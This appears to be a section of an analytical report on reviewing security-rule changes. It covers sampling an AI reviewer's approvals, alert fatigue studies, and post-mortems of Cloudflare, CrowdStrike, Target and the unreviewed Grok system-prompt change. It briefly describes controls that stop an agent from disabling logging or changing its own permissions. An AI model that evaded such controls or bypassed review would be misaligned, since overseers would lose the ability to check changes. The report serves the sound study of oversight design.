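A company that automates review can still have people check a sample of the decisions, as Sophos does. A careful reviewer with ten minutes for each sampled case may judge better than someone who clicks through every prompt. But sampling works best for measuring an error rate, and it catches few individual errors. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 1,000 rules, ten of them bad, and a person re-examines 50 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad rule is about 40%. If the person catches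 70% of the bad rules they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 30%.

A company can improve these odds by sampling more of the rules where a mistake would be serious or hard to notice, such as those that loosen the defence or apply to every assistant. It can also sample rejected proposals to find out whether the AI reviewer is discarding useful rules. The person checking the sample will still see few bad rules, just as the radiologists who missed 30% of planted cancers saw few cancers.

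Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and a change to a live defence rule will often be one. By default, auto mode also blocks the agent from switching off logging or changing its own permissions, both of which resemble loosening a defence. An AI reviewer is therefore easier to justify for narrow rules that tighten a defence, and that a company can quickly reverse, than for rules that loosen one.

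### Changing the alerts themselves

Some researchers have tried to make people more attentive without reducing the number of decisions. Anderson, Vance and colleagues designed security warnings that look different each time they appear. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), they used brain scans to measure people's responses to repeated warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw an ordinary warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance changed.

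*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) describes the group's follow-up, a three-week field experiment to test whether people made safer choices, which a brain scan does not measure. People installing phone apps saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Their compliance fell over the three weeks, but much less among those who saw varied warnings.

Varied warnings are easy to produce, but they address only habituation, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A new colour or layout may prompt a reviewer to look at the export rule again, but the reviewer will not learn from it that the blocked customers wanted their own data. Reviewers also need to find the same facts quickly each time, so a company would do better to vary the warning and keep the layout of the evidence the same.

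Hospitals have tried interrupting doctors less often. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about dangerous drug combinations. One interrupted doctors for every warning, while the other ranked the warnings by severity and showed the least serious ones without interrupting. Doctors accepted 29% of the interrupting warnings at the hospital that ranked warnings and 10% at the other.

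The study compared two hospitals without randomisation, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result. The hospital with ranked warnings also did not let doctors override the most severe ones, so their acceptance of those warnings does not show better judgment. A company that ranked rule changes in a similar way might hold every change that loosens a rule until somebody approves it, and collect minor tightening changes in a daily list. A wrongly ranked change would get less attention, so the company would have to check the ranking too.

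Airports use software to insert test pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners learn afterwards whether they spotted them. This gives the airport a catch rate for each screener and makes targets less rare. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay willing to report targets when these became rare again. This was a laboratory study, so it does not establish how much planted images help at a checkpoint.

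In rule review, planting bad rules among the real ones would measure the share of bad rules that reviewers catch, which is missing from approval records. If a reviewer received one planted rule a week, 50 weeks of results would measure a catch rate of 70% to within about 13 percentage points. Each planted rule would take as long to review as a real one, and the software would have to stop it from going live if the reviewer approved it. The faults would also need to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to recognise the tests.

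### Rotation, runs of approvals and personal trends

Yu and colleagues, who found rising approval of AI-written code on GitHub, propose three remedies but did not test them. One is to rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the machine-written work. This might help if approval rises because of repetition, as their data suggest. But reviewers also learn from experience to recognise bad rules, and a security team with two qualified people has little room to rotate.

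They would also have a second person inspect the work of anyone who approves a long run of changes. Such a run is less informative when approval is more common. At the GitHub reviewers' 42.4% approval rate, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 5,300 sets of ten. At the 97% rate for Claude Code's prompts, even 50 in a row would happen about 22% of the time. Where nearly every rule deserves approval, auditing long runs would mostly pick out people who had done nothing wrong, and checking a random sample would take less work.

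Their remaining proposal is to show reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside the defects later found in what they approved. The defects are more useful, since a rising approval rate could mean either careless reviewing or better code. Similar feedback may have helped the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. A company with few rule changes could give such feedback without a dashboard by taking each reviewer through the messages blocked by a rule they had approved a month earlier.

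## Incident reports of faulty rules and ignored alerts

Sampling reviewers' decisions and planting bad rules both measure ordinary mistakes, but they reveal little about the rare changes that take down everything they were meant to protect. The main evidence on those changes comes from post-mortems, the accounts that companies publish after a failure.

Companies write post-mortems about failures that customers noticed, so they leave out bad rules that a reviewer stopped and rules that turned away a few people without drawing attention. The reports are usually written by employees of the company at fault, which has a reputation to repair.

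Four updates by the security companies Cloudflare and CrowdStrike are among the best documented incidents. People or ordinary software, not language models, made these changes, and none went to a small group of customers first. The figures come from the companies, except for the number of crashed computers, which comes from TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

| Update | Purpose | Damage | Time until reversal |
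|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2 July 2019 | A rule against attacks on websites | Traffic fell by about 80% | 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Two rules to detect new attacks on Windows | More than 8 million computers crashed | 78 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A routine update to a bot detector | Most core traffic stopped | About three hours |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Switching off a testing tool | Customers with 28% of traffic got errors | 25 minutes |

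### A firewall rule that passed review

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and its firewall checks each request against thousands of rules. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a small change to the rules against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. An engineer merged the change at 13:31, after someone had approved it. It passed its automated tests at 13:37, and at 13:42 software sent it to the whole network within seconds. The first alarm came at 13:45.

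The fault was in a text pattern whose critical part amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching software first matches all the text to the first "anything", finds no equals sign left, releases one character and tries again. With two "anythings" side by side, it may have to try every way of dividing the text between them. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, while a text about seven times as long takes 555, or 24 times as many. On real requests, these retries used up nearly all of Cloudflare's processing power for web traffic.

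The tests ran a huge collection of harmful and harmless requests through the firewall to check whether it blocked the right ones. They did not measure processor use, and the new rule did not noticeably lengthen the test run. A safeguard against runaway patterns would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier. The rule was in "simulate" mode, Cloudflare's version of shadow mode, so it blocked nothing, but it still ran and did the same damage as a live rule.

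A reviewer could have seen this fault in the text of the change. After the outage, Cloudflare's staff checked all 3,868 rules by hand for the same problem. But the pattern was well over 100 characters long, and the team was handling about eight rule changes a day. Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes, from the pattern itself to slow status page updates, but does not include the approval, so it is impossible to tell whether the reviewer read the pattern closely or relied on the tests.

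The outage does not show that Cloudflare's reviewers were generally careless. The team had handled 476 change requests in 60 days, and the company had not had a global outage for six years. Graham-Cumming does not say how many faulty rules reviewers rejected in that time.

The planned method of reversing the change required building the firewall software twice, so engineers chose instead to shut the firewall down worldwide. They then lost several minutes because Cloudflare protects its control panel with its own products, which were also down. Customers' websites recovered by 14:09, but the firewall stayed off until 14:52. Removing one bad rule therefore left Cloudflare without any of its firewall rules for about 45 minutes, although its other protections kept running.

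### A fault outside the rule

CrowdStrike's rules run inside a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. Engineers write a rule by filling in the fields of a template. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template introduced that February. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look one up. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a particular value there, and the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

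A reviewer would have seen an ordinary entry in a field that the template listed. CrowdStrike's validator could not detect the fault either, because it checked the rule against the template's definition and not against the sensor. Finding the fault required comparing the definition with the sensor's code or running the rule on a real computer. CrowdStrike had run a stress test in March with a sample rule, but did not repeat the test for each new rule.

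CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the rules: the March test, trust in the validator, and the success of four earlier rules from the same template. All four had a wildcard in the last field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked. Neither account mentions a person examining the July rules before release. Customers could not have stopped the rules, because the option to stay one or two versions behind applied only to the sensor software.

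CrowdStrike's reversal protected only computers that had not yet received the update. The others were stuck restarting. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of sensors were back online. A company that relies on withdrawing rules needs to know that affected machines can still receive the correction.

### Off switches and automatic updates

In December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. This required its firewall to read more of each request, and engineers were introducing that change gradually. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the engineers then found an internal testing tool could not handle the larger requests. They turned the tool off using a switch that was designed to disable faulty rules and takes effect across the whole network within seconds.

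The tool depended on a rule whose only action was to run a set of test rules. Nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results of the tests it had skipped. When it found none, it returned errors to visitors. The errors affected customers who used Cloudflare's standard rules on an older version of its software.

A reviewer would have read a request to turn off a tool that had no effect on customers. The bug was in years-old code, and the engineers followed the standard procedure for the switch. The sample review request for the export rule included a promise that the rule could be switched off at any time. A company should test that promise on each kind of rule before relying on it.

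Cloudflare's outage on 18 November is a closer parallel to a defence that updates itself. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file listing the traits it should consider, which software regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The list grew from about 60 traits to more than the 200 that the traffic software could accept, and the software crashed.

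At that pace, a person would have had to approve 288 files a day. An automatic check on the length of the list, with an instruction to keep the old file if the new one failed the check, would have been enough. Instead, engineers had to find the cause while the database alternated between producing good and bad files. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made them suspect an attack. They eventually stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file by hand.

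### What staged release would have contained

In a staged release, a company applies a change to a small group first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare already released software this way in 2019. A new version went first to a location that only employees used, then to a few non-paying customers, then to three trial locations with ordinary traffic. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to attacks. CrowdStrike likewise staged releases of its sensor software but not of its rules.

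All four faults caused errors or crashes soon after the change took effect, so releasing each change to a small group first would probably have exposed them. Reading the change would not have been enough to catch the fault in the CrowdStrike and December cases. The first group has to be representative, though. In December, a trial limited to customers on Cloudflare's newer software would have found nothing wrong.

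A staged release can also miss a fault that nothing has triggered. CrowdStrike had released the February version of its sensor in stages, but the mismatch went undetected because no rule yet used the last field.

Gradual release also needs a way to stop a faulty change. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an automated clean-up task, not a security rule, that was supposed to withdraw only the blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. A badly formed query selected all of them. The task ran for 50 minutes and withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer shut it down. Because it ran slowly, about three-quarters of the blocks remained, but at the same rate it would have withdrawn the rest in under two and a half more hours. Code review and tests had gone well, but they focused on what a customer would do by hand rather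 than on the task running on its own.

A bad security rule may produce no errors. Suppose the invented company applies its export rule to 5% of its 5,000 daily requests. The rule would turn away seven or eight customers a day, and a monitor that looked for crashes would detect nothing wrong. In the November outage, customers on Cloudflare's older software saw no error pages, but every request got a bot score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A rule that wrongly loosens the defence could look even better in a trial, because there would be fewer alarms. When security rules are released in stages, somebody therefore needs to examine which messages the new rule treats differently.

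Releasing a rule in stages leaves customers outside the first group exposed to the attack for longer. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare planned to release firewall rules in stages but keep instant release for emergencies. The rule that had caused the outage was not an emergency change. Both outages in 2025 came through other kinds of settings, which Cloudflare still released everywhere at once. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing a repeat, concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary".

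By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release to most of its internal settings, with software that monitors each stage and reverses a change if something goes wrong. It had also begun using AI reviewers to enforce coding rules, and says these rules would have blocked the code behind both 2025 outages. Cloudflare wrote the rules after it knew what those faults were, so catching them would be little evidence of how many unknown faults the rules will catch.

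### A prompt change that skipped review

Tests and stages do not help if somebody can bypass them to change the live system. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

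xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape all its replies. These instructions are not a defence rule, but they work like one written in plain language. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement. Somebody made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, which it said "was circumvented in this incident".

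Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that xAI says it reversed the change. Unlike the CrowdStrike fault, this one would probably have been obvious to anyone who read the new text.

The explanation comes from xAI itself, and "circumvented" could mean, for example, that someone edited the live prompt directly or persuaded a colleague to approve the change unread. xAI promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests direct editing. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports a similar incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change.

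Review at xAI seems to have been a procedure that staff were supposed to follow but that the software did not enforce. NIST's requirement that software block unapproved changes to high-impact systems would address this weakness. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts and planned a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss. Both measures could shorten an incident, but neither prevents an unapproved change from going live.

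### Why Target did not act on its alerts

In November 2013, thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's defences detected the attack, but the company failed to respond effectively, and the thieves took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives the fullest public timeline, which committee staff compiled from press reports and outside analyses. Target's antivirus software detected malicious activity on a server around 28 November. On 30 November, a newer detection system from FireEye raised an alert as the thieves installed a program on the same server to send the stolen data out. The system raised more alerts when they updated the program on 2 December,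 the day the data began to leave. Target started investigating only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. A response within about two days of the first FireEye alert might have kept the data inside Target's network.

One possible explanation is that analysts received too many alerts. Target's chief financial officer told the committee that its systems logged more than a billion activities a day (Mulligan (2014), in *Written Testimony*). Software reduced these to a few hundred events for the security operations centre, whose staff opened dozens of cases a day. The Senate staff suggest that analysts may have taken the FireEye alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but the Senate staff had no evidence of how often it did. However, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, a monitoring team in Bangalore had noticed the alert and notified the operations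 centre in Minneapolis.

That handover also makes unclear authority less likely to be the main cause. Target had a set route for passing on alerts, and the Bangalore team used it. FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed this, so people had to decide. None of these accounts suggests that the staff in Minneapolis lacked the authority to act.

Poor context explains the evidence better. The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", which could apply to anything from a nuisance to a major theft. FireEye's system had also identified the outside servers that would receive the data, and the antivirus software had flagged the same machine, but an analyst would have had to put these facts together. In Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, a Target spokeswoman says that the team evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not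 warrant immediate follow up". If so, the team reviewed the warning but misjudged it.

The spokeswoman was defending a company under investigation, however, and had reason to prefer "evaluated" to "ignored". None of the accounts establishes what the analysts had on their screens or how long they spent on the alert. The volume of events may still have contributed, because people with hundreds to review have less time to connect two warnings about one server.

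Reviewers could also ignore a flag about a rejected proposal if it reads only "validation failed". An analyst at Target would have found it harder to ignore a message such as "An unknown program on this server is preparing to send files to these outside addresses, and the antivirus software flagged the same server two days ago. The program will stay in place until you remove it."
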